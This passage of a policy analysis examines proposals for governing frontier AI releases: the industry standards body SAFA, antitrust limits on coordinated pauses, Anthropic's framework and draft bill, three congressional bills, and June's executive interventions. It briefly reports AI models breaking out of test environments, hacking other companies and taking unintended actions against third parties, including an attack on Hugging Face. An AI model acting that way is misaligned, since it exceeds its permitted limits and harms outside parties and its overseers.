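The government briefly seemed likely to supply that backing. Google had already proposed a FINRA-style structure in a June policy paper, and Hassabis had briefed the administration before he published his essay. Three days after the essay appeared, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) describes Bessent's version as an independent regulator that would report to the SEC. It was meant to satisfy both Wall Street firms worried about hacking and AI companies annoyed by the government's improvised interventions in June. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing the plan, but President Trump had not yet done so. The people who described the plan could not say what tests it would require, who would fund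 the regulator or what exactly the SEC would do.

Officials drafted an executive order, but it did not win enough support within the administration, Stan reported. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, 李's Chinese account of reporting by the American technology publication The Information, links the failure to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government became more involved. Congress was also moving slowly, with the November elections approaching.

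An executive order can direct federal agencies, but Thomas considers legislation essential for making membership compulsory and the body's rules binding. Even if the order had been signed, the planned body would therefore have been weaker than FINRA.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google began discussing a standards body before September 12, when Anthropic's Dario Amodei publicly called for AI companies to coordinate on testing and auditing, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed the joint work on September 15. On September 24, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies would go ahead with the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) without government oversight and hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027.

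SAFA would reportedly have four tasks: supporting outside testing of models before deployment, writing rules for reporting safety and security incidents, turning the labs' earlier voluntary promises into specific standards, and setting qualifications for independent auditors. All of these are useful, especially the auditor qualifications, because auditors will soon have yearly audits to do in Illinois.

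The companies have not decided whether SAFA would test models itself. 李 reports that some members of the working group think CAISI lacks the resources for increasingly complex tests and want to add more, but the group has not decided how the two bodies would divide the work. The companies also have not explained how SAFA would enforce anything. The table compares SAFA with FINRA and with the compulsory stage of Hassabis's plan.

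| | FINRA | Hassabis's body, compulsory stage | SAFA, as reported in September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must companies take part? | Yes, under federal law | Yes, to deploy a frontier model in the US | No legal duty |
| Who approves the rules? | The SEC | A federal overseer, not named | No government body |
| Where can a company appeal? | The SEC, then a federal court | Not stated | Not stated |
| What can happen to a company that disobeys? | Fines, suspension or expulsion from the business | Exclusion of the model from the US market | Not stated |

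SAFA would copy FINRA's private form and industry funding without any of the three legal supports that make FINRA's decisions enforceable. For now it is closer to an ordinary standards organisation such as ISO.

Meta and many developers of open models would probably fall outside SAFA's first round of assessments. They could face its standards later if their models crossed its capability threshold, but the plan gives SAFA no way to make them comply. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft both praised Hassabis's proposal, though neither of their companies is among SAFA's three founders. Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. In a blog post quoted by The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), he said the dispute was over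 who writes the rules and whose interests they protect. SAFA's design gives his complaint some basis, because the founders would help decide which rivals' models count as frontier models.

The working group was considering well-known people to run the body, including former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and Arati Prabhakar, who led the White House science office under President Biden. 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026) reported that the companies had approached Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser until June, about becoming chief executive. The group had not formally contacted some of the other candidates.

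A person involved with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group that the same three companies founded with Microsoft in 2023, was sceptical. This person thought companies and policymakers sometimes create a new organisation to respond to public concern without solving the problem. By early December the companies had not announced SAFA's launch, and Hassabis's hope of a working body before year-end looked unlikely to come true.

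### What a credible body would need

Nine days after Hassabis's essay, three specialists published a list of conditions for a body of this kind through the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, accept that the FINRA form could work. Vinh Nguyen was the chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, and Elham Tabassi was the chief AI adviser at NIST. They argue that the details will decide whether anyone trusts the result:

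- **Separate the money.** Only non-industry funds should pay for the specifications that define "safe" and "tested". AI companies could pay for shared testing equipment and software, while independent institutions carried out the evaluations.
- **Tie funding to access.** Companies should commit money and access for several years in the same agreement, so that they cannot quietly withdraw either. Access should include models that they use only internally.
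- **Plan for secrets.** The body should decide before its first classified finding what to publish, what to tell only the lab and what to classify. A small group with security clearances could pass on intelligence about threats without writing the tests.
- **Make evaluation a career.** Evaluators need stable jobs, and conflict rules should keep the work from becoming a stepping stone to a job at a frontier company.
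- **Admit what tests cannot yet show.** The body should certify a company's processes and continuous monitoring, because a certificate based on one test of one model soon goes out of date.
- **Give outsiders seats.** Allied governments and public-interest groups should take part from the start, with protected funding to assess effects on matters such as privacy.

The first condition is the hardest for the industry's plans to meet. Hassabis wants industry to fund the whole body, and SAFA's founders would pay for the standards that apply to them. Nguyen and colleagues do not say who would provide the neutral funding. But writing specifications costs much less than running large models through thousands of tests, so a modest public grant or a group of foundations might be enough.

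SAFA could meet the condition on access without waiting for Congress. Its founders could sign contracts that guarantee testers several years of access to unreleased models, which would be an improvement on CAISI's voluntary agreements. SAFA would need the government's cooperation to meet the condition on classified work, because a private body cannot obtain clearances or intelligence without it.

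The certification advice also poses a problem for Hassabis's plan. He wants a model to pass before it goes on sale, which is the kind of snapshot that Nguyen and colleagues distrust. The body could address this by making a pass temporary and requiring the developer to keep testing after release. It would then need the power to withdraw a pass, but a model with millions of users is harder to stop than one not yet released.

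The Cato Institute proposes dividing the work further among several private evaluation bodies, each under the federal agency that already has expertise in its subject. A body for biological risks, for example, might answer to the Department of Health and Human Services. Evaluators could compete to develop better methods, and CAISI would set the minimum standard for all of them. The institute acknowledges that a lab might look for the most lenient evaluator. A federal agency would either make any decision to stop a lab from deploying a model or promptly review that decision before it took effect.

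### What happens when a model fails

Suppose a SAFA member's new model fails a test because it can break into hospital networks and its safeguards are easy to defeat. The member thinks the test is unrealistic and releases the model anyway.

Under a full statutory scheme like the one Thomas describes, the body's enforcement staff would first try to agree on repairs with the developer. If that failed, the developer could appeal to the body's board, then to the government supervisor and finally to a federal court. The private body could impose lighter penalties, such as extra testing, while the supervisor kept the power to suspend a model or impose a large fine. Congress would still have to decide whether the model stayed off the market during the appeal, which might outlast the model's commercial life.

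SAFA, as planned, would have much less power. It could publish the result and expel the member. Publicity might alarm customers and insurers, and might prompt the government to issue another export-control directive. But an expelled member could keep selling the model. Contracts could add financial penalties if the members agreed to them in advance and a court would enforce them.

State law offers a partial substitute. California can already penalise a large developer that departs from its own published safety framework, so a company could commit in that framework not to release a model that fails a SAFA test. The penalty for breaking that commitment would be small, and the company could amend the framework later. But SAFA's founders could make this commitment now, and whether they do would be a fair test of how serious they are about the project.

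If an outsider such as Meta or a Chinese developer released a failing model, SAFA would have no member to expel and no contract to enforce. Its founders might then be tempted to act together, for instance by agreeing that Google's cloud business would not host any model SAFA had not approved.

Such an agreement could break the law. In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), a manufacturer alleged that an association of gas companies had denied its heater a seal of approval and that utilities then refused to supply gas for it. It also alleged that the association's tests were arbitrary and that competitors had influenced them. The Supreme Court held that these allegations, if true, described an illegal boycott. Google can usually choose its own cloud customers, but choosing them by agreement with OpenAI and Anthropic carries a much greater legal risk.

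A statute could reach outsiders more safely. Thomas would prohibit cloud hosts and resellers from offering a foreign closed model until the self-regulatory body had certified that version for sale in the United States. For open-weight models, he would have the government supervisor keep a register of versions that had passed publicly funded tests. A business that deployed a registered version would have to attest that it had not weakened the safeguards. Thomas admits that individuals could still download unregistered models from abroad, but he expects the rule to work better for companies, which account for most of the use.

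### Agreements to delay and antitrust law

The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But they treat a few kinds, including price-fixing and agreements to limit output, as illegal "per se", whatever the companies' reasons. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that a court could treat a coordinated pause as illegal per se, because the labs would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products.

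A safety motive may not protect them from antitrust liability. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the defence because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic when the danger is catastrophic and falls mostly on people who never bought the product. Still, a company's lawyers would have to plan for years of litigation and damages of three times the loss.

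The legal risk depends on how the arrangement works. Felstead examines a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which, if one lab's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, other labs also pause work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. If each lab decides for itself, under public pressure, there is no agreement and little legal risk, but a cautious lab may pause alone. A contract to pause, signed by all the labs, makes the scheme much stronger but also strengthens the legal case against it. A middle option is for each lab to contract separately with the same auditor, whose findings trigger the pauses. This is easier to defend than a joint contract, though one lab's failed test still holds back another lab's product. Verification and penalties make any version more effective, but they also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement exists.

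SAFA's less ambitious tasks carry less antitrust risk. Publishing a test method leaves each company free to release what it likes, and courts generally judge standard-setting under the rule of reason. A promise by every member to withhold any model that fails would be riskier, and an agreement on a general slowdown would be riskier still. A purely private body would therefore take the most legal risk by copying the part of Hassabis's plan that is most useful for stopping a release.

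On September 18, four people who pay for AI subscriptions filed a proposed class action in California against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They argue that the companies illegally agreed to slow development and so reduced the value of the subscriptions (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Much of their evidence comes from September 12, when Amodei published his call for a slowdown and the leaders of the other three companies publicly endorsed it. The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own. Their case looks weak if it rests mainly on public statements, because executives can endorse an idea without agreeing to carry it out together. A signed SAFA membership agreement that delayed products would give future plaintiffs much better evidence.

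FINRA is better protected from antitrust liability because the SEC supervises it. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange had ordered its members to cut their private telephone lines to two outside brokers without giving the brokers a hearing. The Supreme Court held the exchange liable under antitrust law, partly because the SEC had no power to review such decisions. In 1975 the Court reached the opposite result over the exchange's fixed commissions, which the SEC had the power to supervise. Federal oversight would give SAFA some legal protection as well as public credibility, and the founders gave up both when they went ahead without it.

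Several remedies for the antitrust problem are available, and they cover different activities. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) recommends that Congress copy a 2015 cybersecurity law that lets companies share information about threats without breaking antitrust law. *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) describes a bipartisan bill from Senators Banks and Schiff that would create a narrow exemption of this type for AI labs. The bill would help SAFA collect incident reports, but it would not protect an agreement to hold back a model.

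Government guidance would be quicker. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and asked for views on new ones in February 2026. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, urged the agencies to include clear safe harbours for work on AI safety and cybersecurity. The labs could also ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan in advance. Either step would reduce the risk of a federal case, but neither would stop state attorneys general or private plaintiffs from suing.

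Congress could protect agreements to delay a release from antitrust liability by amending the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. The act already requires courts to judge joint research ventures under the rule of reason and can limit damages to actual losses, but it excludes agreements that restrict output. Felstead proposes a narrow exception for restrictions that demonstrably reduce a risk, under a transparent, time-limited process that is open to review. The cleanest solution would be a law ordering developers to stop at specified thresholds, since a company obeying it would not be conspiring with its competitors.

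Critics doubt that the companies need an exemption. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a "ruse". This suspicion is reasonable if an exemption would let the leading labs discuss prices, customers or ordinary launch dates. It is less persuasive against Felstead's version, which would apply only to a specific danger and then expire. Even that version would need an outsider to decide when the danger was real, because the companies in the agreement would profit from a delay that also held back their rivals.

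Thomas writes that the plan could start before Congress acts if the president used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between companies and shield them from antitrust liability. SAFA could then write testing guidelines and submit them to CAISI for approval, and federal agencies could buy only from developers that followed them. This would require the cooperation of the president, who by September was dismissing warnings about AI as "hoaxes".

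## The view that a public agency should have legal power to block

Those who favor public control want Congress to give an agency the power to refuse a release and to enforce the refusal against anyone, because neither a developer's promises nor a private standards body can bind a company that objects.

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that he would create a new agency to license AI development above a certain scale of capabilities, with the power to take a licence away. Two months later Markus Anderljung and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, published *Frontier AI Regulation*. The paper argued that dangerous abilities can emerge unexpectedly, that developers struggle to make a released model reliably safe, and that such abilities then spread quickly. It proposed common safety standards, and registration and reporting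 so that governments could see what companies were building. To enforce the standards, it suggested a supervisor with the power to penalise companies, or a licensing system.

The federal government later came to worry about overregulation and opposed state attempts to regulate frontier models, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. By June 2026 OpenAI was asking Congress to deny CAISI the power that Altman had wanted for a regulator three years earlier.

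### Who bears the risk

A company that sells access to a model and a customer who buys it both expect to gain. If someone used the model to start an epidemic, most of the people who died would have had no part in that sale, and nobody would have asked for their consent.

Suppose a release would bring $3 billion in benefits, including $2 billion in profit for the developer, and carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster costing $5 trillion. The expected harm is $5 billion, so the public would be better off without the release. But a developer worth $500 billion can lose no more than that, so its own expected loss is $500 million and the release is still profitable. Stricter liability would not change this, because the developer has nothing more to pay with. These figures are invented, and if the chance of disaster were one in ten thousand, the release would be worth making. Because the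 decision depends so heavily on a probability that nobody can estimate precisely, there is a good case for not leaving it to the company that would profit.

Only a legislature can bind every seller to someone else's estimate of a model's risk. Federal agencies have only the powers that Congress gives them, and the administration had to rely on an export law when it forced Anthropic's models offline in June. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides questions of vast economic and political significance. A general approval system for AI based on old statutes would be open to the same challenge.

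Members of Congress tend to argue from past failures. Schiff (2026) writes in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that Congress failed when it let technology companies regulate themselves on social media, and that legislation covering every AI company is needed. Representative Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, pointed to models that break out of test environments and hack other companies, and said that "no industry gets to police itself" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

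### What Anthropic proposed

On June 10, 2026, two days before the government used the export directive against it, Anthropic supported a public power to block releases. In an essay that day, Dario Amodei wrote that frontier models should be rigorously tested and audited, like cars, airplanes or drugs. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* reported that he wanted the release of models that fell short of high safety standards to be "blocked or reversed".

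The United States regulates those three products differently. A company cannot sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. A new airliner needs a certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration before it carries passengers, and the agency can ground a model already in service, as it did with the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019. Carmakers, by contrast, certify their own cars, and the road safety regulator can order a recall afterwards.

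A law can require approval in advance, or it can give an agency the power to intervene. If the agency does nothing, because it is short of staff or has not noticed a problem, the product stays off the market under an approval law but stays on it under an intervention law. An approval law also puts the burden of proof on the company, whereas an agency that intervenes usually has to justify doing so.

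Amodei's airliner comparison suggests that models would need approval before release. The proposal that accompanied his essay, the Advanced AI Framework (Anthropic, 2026), is less definite. The framework would apply to developers that train models with more than 10^25 computing operations (a tenth of the amount in the state laws) and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. It covers four kinds of catastrophic risk: biological weapons, offensive hacking, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up any of the other three.

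Developers would test their models for each risk and publish a summary of the results. They would issue a system card, a document about a model's abilities and safeguards, with each materially more capable release, and a report on their overall risks at least every six months. An independent evaluator would see the unredacted documents and the most capable models, and would publish a review that said where it disagreed. A government agency could then act if it found one of four violations:

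1. The developer or evaluator has not completed and published the required documents.
2. The evaluator was not qualified or not sufficiently disinterested.
3. The evaluator did not have enough time or access to do the job properly.
4. The developer's risk assessment or the independent evaluation found that the models, "as deployed", pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm even with their safeguards.

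The agency could seek fines or a ban on releasing further covered models until the developer had fixed the problem. In extreme cases, it could require the developer to restrict models people were already using.

None of this requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model, so in terms of Amodei's comparison, Anthropic's mechanism is closer to a car recall than to an aircraft certificate. The system card is due when the model goes on general release, and the evaluator reviews the developer's latest risk report, which may be months old by then. The fourth violation concerns models already deployed, and the ban applies to later ones. A dangerous model could therefore reach customers before the agency had grounds to act. However, risk reports must also cover internal models that are substantially riskier than the public ones. If the developer admitted in a report that such a model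 posed a significant danger, the agency might be able to step in before its public launch.

Anthropic recommends the testing and publication duties outright, but lists the powers to block under "possible approaches", which legislators can "mix and match" with safeguards against misuse. One of those safeguards would forbid the agency to act on its own assessment of risk, so CAISI could not ban a model solely because it had found a grave danger that both the developer and its evaluator had missed. Anthropic says policymakers could begin with a lighter approach and revisit it as models advance. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's public summary, presents the same ideas under the heading "Enforcement and regulatory authority with teeth".

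The framework's penalties would be larger than those under state laws. It ties fines to a company's worldwide revenue and raises them for repeated violations, but does not specify a percentage. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, a 1 per cent fine would be $200 million, compared with a maximum of $3 million under the New York and Illinois laws.

Four months later, Anthropic chose among the options it had listed and circulated a draft bill to lawmakers. Politico published the draft on October 16. According to New Vision's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* (2026), a spokesperson said that the bill requires developers to test their most powerful models, publish the findings, submit to independent evaluation and maintain strong security. To stop a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines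 its ‘safety first’ approach*, reports that the judge would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators. The judge would also have to consider the harm a blocking order would do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objected that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model on the market.

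Anthropic had just lost 18 days of sales to an unexplained order, so it had reason to want a judge involved. But the draft also let evaluators certify themselves, although the June framework had suggested licensing them, and it never allowed the Commerce Department to set a standard for what counts as safe. It would also have overridden the three state laws, although in June Anthropic had opposed overriding state law unless the federal rules were at least as strong as its framework. In Hashim's reading, the draft would arguably have made it harder to block a dangerous model than it is now. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the language on state law was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

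### Two designs from outside the industry

In his Third Way memo, Sexton argues that each model should need approval before launch. Somebody would have to decide whether it is safe to release, and a model that failed would stay off the market. He would let trusted defenders of critical infrastructure use a model first, and he wants every decision to be time-limited and as reversible as possible.

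Sexton offers two candidates for the job and does not choose between them. CAISI could decide, since it is in the same department as the office that runs export controls and can use classified information more easily than a private firm, but the White House could pressure it. Alternatively, the government could license private auditors and let them decide. They might be faster and harder for politicians to influence, but the labs would pay them.

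ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* is more specific and leaves less to private firms. The federal government would set minimum standards for developers' safety frameworks and raise them over time. It could relax a technical requirement if the science improved, but could not lower the margin of safety. Government examiners would test the models and inspect the companies, following the example of the Federal Reserve teams that permanently supervise the largest banks. Private evaluators might share the work later, but the government would keep doing some of it in every field and would alone decide whether a framework was good enough. The law would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

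Under ARI's plan, a developer that follows an adequate framework needs no separate permission to launch a model. But the framework must state the conditions for stopping, and if examiners and the developer disagree over whether a safeguard is adequate, work on the model halts until they settle the dispute. This comes close to requiring approval whenever an examiner objects. It would also apply to a model used only internally, because ARI counts internal use as deployment.

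ARI adds an emergency order for unforeseen dangers that the standards do not cover. A senior official could halt development, internal use or public release, or recall a model, with immediate effect. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of "present or imminent severe harm". That evidence may be hard to find for a model that nobody outside the company has used. The ordinary standards would therefore have to prevent most of the dangerous releases, and the emergency power would matter mainly after something had started to go wrong.

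### Three bills in Congress

By early December 2026, three serious bills proposed giving a federal agency the power to block AI models, but none had passed. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, find that all three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations for advanced models, and let the government stop dangerous ones. They call it "a remarkable shift" that none of the bills would override stronger state laws. As recently as September, Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described a Senate draft that combined a power to block with an override of state AI laws.

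| | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsor | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer |
| What must happen before a release? | The developer follows its own safety framework | The regulator approves the model | Government evaluators test the model against federal standards |
| Who evaluates? | Licensed private organisations | Private organisations | Government staff inside the company |
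| How can the government stop a model? | By intervening against a dangerous one | By refusing approval | By blocking a release, or by emergency order |

**The FRONTIER Act** is the oldest of the three and requires the least of developers before launch. It grew out of the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft of nearly 300 pages that Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released in June. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, expresses some surprise that the two introduced the draft's core as a bill within seven weeks.

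The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (July 2026) would require large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must explain how the company reviews its test results to decide whether to deploy a model and whether to use it internally, so the company makes both decisions. Independent verification organisations, which are private bodies licensed by the Commerce Department, would also assess the very largest developers. They would judge whether a developer's safeguards reduce catastrophic risk enough for the model's anticipated benefits to outweigh it.

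According to Sexton, if such an organisation finds an "imminent catastrophic risk", it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend or restrict the model, even during development. This power could stop a release if the warning came early enough. But nobody has to check each model for that particular risk before launch, and a developer doesn't have to wait for an assessor's answer.

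The bill's definitions set a lower bar for blocking an unreleased model than the word "imminent" suggests. They define an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk, much as in the state laws, need only be "foreseeable and material". Read literally, the definitions require the risk to be present even if the disaster is not near, so a model that could help somebody build a pathogen next year would qualify today. A developer would certainly argue in court for the narrower reading, that the disaster itself must be near. Congress could avoid the argument by stating which reading it intends.

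Trahan published a summary of a revised version on November 19 and promised the full text later, according to Targeted News Service. The July bill would have overridden new state laws on auditing, incident reporting and risk disclosure for frontier models, according to a favourable analysis by FAI, the Foundation for American Innovation. The revision leaves stronger state laws in place. It has also lost its formal Republican support. Three of the six members who introduced the July bill were Republicans, but Obernolte has not sponsored the revision, although Trahan says they are still talking. The revision still relies on private evaluators and sets no binding federal safety standards, so it would not supply the minimum that ARI wants. In July, ARI gave the bill a mixed verdict in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026).

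**The MONITOR Act**, which Targeted News Service lists among the releases of December 3, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. It is the only one of the three that Hashim and colleagues describe as a full licensing regime, and they say it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. The outcomes are comparable, since officials decided in June which models could stay on sale, but a statute would apply to every covered developer, not only those that had attracted attention.

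Private organisations would do the evaluations, so the regulator's decisions could be no better than the reports it received. As with any licensing law, the effect would also depend on how long the regulator may take and what happens if it runs late. If developers must keep waiting, an underfunded office could delay the whole industry without deciding anything, whereas it would delay nobody under OpenAI's blueprint. The comparison in Transformer doesn't give a deadline for Schiff's regulator or a starting date for the licences.

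**The SAFE AI Act**, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies deployed them internally or publicly. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The Act stops short of licensing, because the Secretary would have to step in to stop a model. But the evaluators would ensure that the government knew about the model in time, whereas under FRONTIER the Secretary would depend on a warning from a private firm.

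The draft goes beyond releases. CAISI could require companies to observe "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or limits on what they put into developing a model, and to keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues write that CAISI could, in effect, ban fully automated AI research. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, which would have covered July's attack on Hugging Face. Kelley (2026) reported in August, in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, that the same attack led Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, to try to add language on containing models to the act.

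The weakness of SAFE is its timetable. Emergency orders would be available almost at once, but most of the other measures would start after 18 months. If the president signed the bill in March 2027, the main tests would begin in September 2028. Until then the Secretary could halt a model that posed what Jacobs called a "serious and immediate danger", but would have to learn of the danger from voluntary testing or the news. The July version of FRONTIER set shorter deadlines, giving officials 180 days to write the main rules and requiring frameworks and yearly audits within a year. But the assessments would not mean much unless a private evaluation industry grew just as fast.

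Other members of Congress have proposed measures at either extreme. A bipartisan bill from Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The bill would grant only this power to intervene. Senator Bernie Sanders would ban superintelligence permanently and create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry, according to Barrett's *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026). The ban would apply regardless of how a system performed on tests.

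All these bills will lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control Congress, which should help, but SAFE is the only one of the three main bills with formal support from both parties. A law would also need President Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto.

### Delay, expertise and incumbents

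Supporters of a public power accept that agencies can be slow. Sexton cites the FDA, which in June 2026 approved a sunscreen ingredient that people in Europe and Asia had used for years. Agencies are slow partly because of the incentives officials face. An official who approves a product that causes a disaster will have to explain it to Congress, but one who delays a useful product for six months will rarely hear from the people it would have helped. An AI regulator would have the same incentive to be cautious, and frontier models go out of date much faster than sunscreen ingredients.

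Advocates respond by proposing different designs. Sexton would limit how long a decision can take and give defenders early access, so that some of the benefit arrives during the review. Anthropic and ARI would let most releases proceed without individual approval. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that promotes private verification, expects a competitive market of verifiers to adapt faster than fixed rules, according to his statement on the July bill, as reproduced by Capitol Releases. The agency's workload would also be small. If five developers each released four covered models a year, it would make twenty decisions. CAISI has already completed more evaluations than that, although none of them had to support a decision that a company could challenge in court.

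An intervention law largely avoids the delay of advance approval, but intervention comes too late once an attack has happened or a developer has published a model's weights. Advance approval is worth some delay in those cases, and a law could sensibly require it only for models that cross a severe threshold or whose weights the developer intends to publish.

The objection that the government has too little expertise is the hardest to answer quickly. CAISI's record compared with the British institute's suggests that competence is a constraint today, though ARI may be right that the volume of examinations, rather than competence, will eventually be the constraint. Sexton wants Congress to give CAISI at least $100 million a year, more than six times its current funding. At the salaries Thomas cites, even that would hire only about a hundred good AI engineers. ARI suggests using the special hiring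 and pay rules of a national laboratory.

Private evaluators would not solve this problem. Anthropic concedes that "a mature independent evaluation ecosystem does not yet exist", and ARI gives the same reason for having the government do all the examinations at first. FRONTIER and MONITOR would rely on firms that have mostly not been founded yet, and SAFE would rely on civil servants the government has not yet hired. Khan's suggestion that the government could assess the few frontier labs itself seems right for the next few years. Congress would have to provide the money for this before the legal duty began. Otherwise, the agency would have to either approve models it did not understand or refuse them only because it lacked staff.

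NetChoice, a technology trade group, said the audits and data-sharing in the June draft behind FRONTIER could put trade secrets at risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. David Sacks's charge that big firms want rules only they can afford applies most strongly to licensing, because an established lab would keep selling its approved model while a newcomer waited for approval.

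Advocates reply that their rules would not apply to most newcomers, but the thresholds vary widely. ARI's blueprint would cover any developer that had begun a training run of 10^26 operations and had spent $100 million on training in the past year. That could include a start-up with one large model and no customers. The July version of FRONTIER reserves its licensed assessments for companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. A start-up would be exempt from those assessments, but so would a rich laboratory that had built a dangerous model and sold almost nothing. Anthropic's formula deals with this case better, because high research spending alone meets its financial test.

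Exemptions do not help a new firm that reaches the frontier and has to wait for approval. A fixed deadline would help that firm, as would having the government pay for the tests and give every firm the same ones. Sexton also wants the process to be light enough not to deter responsible competitors. A regulator could go further and retest models already on sale whenever it raised its standards, so that incumbents could not keep old approvals while their rivals had to pass a harder test.

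## Control by the executive branch and its security agencies

In June 2026, without waiting for Congress to pass any of these bills, the federal government used export law to force two Anthropic models offline. Congress wrote that law to keep sensitive technology away from foreign rivals. The same month, OpenAI held back another model at the government's request. Both interventions came within weeks of an executive order that describes government review of new models as voluntary.

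### The case for executive control

Intelligence agencies have information that a laboratory or standards body cannot easily get, such as which foreign groups are trying to obtain a model and which government networks have flaws it could exploit. A model that finds software flaws is far more dangerous the week before a major repair than the week after. During the June episode, an official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that Anthropic's model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its national security systems. The official said this might take a few weeks, an estimate that a private tester could not have made.

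The executive branch can also act under existing law. The Commerce Department can require an export licence and threaten criminal penalties.

The last advantage of executive control is speed. Amazon's chief executive passed a warning about one of Anthropic's models to the Treasury Secretary on a Thursday, and the models were offline by 10 p.m. the next day. Officials allowed one model back for selected users within two weeks, and Commerce Department spokesman Benno Kass then praised the government's pace in Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). An agency that had to follow ordinary rule-making procedures might not have finished drafting its first notice in that time.

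However, outsiders cannot check secret evidence, and officials who decide within a day may act on a report they have not had time to understand. Anthropic made both complaints in June.

### The order of June 2

President Trump's order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026) gave several agencies 60 days to set up a process for reviewing new models. It covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would fall outside it.

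The agencies had to develop classified tests of hacking ability and choose a threshold. A model that passes it is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, decides whether a model qualifies. The director must first consult other officials, including the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser.

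The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it a developer can:

- ask the government whether a model still in development counts as covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners";
- work with the government to choose those partners.

The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, not when the public does. The order doesn't limit how long the partners may have exclusive access. This stage is meant to let defenders use a powerful hacking model to find and fix flaws in their own systems before attackers have the same tool. The order directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get such tools, including covered models where appropriate.

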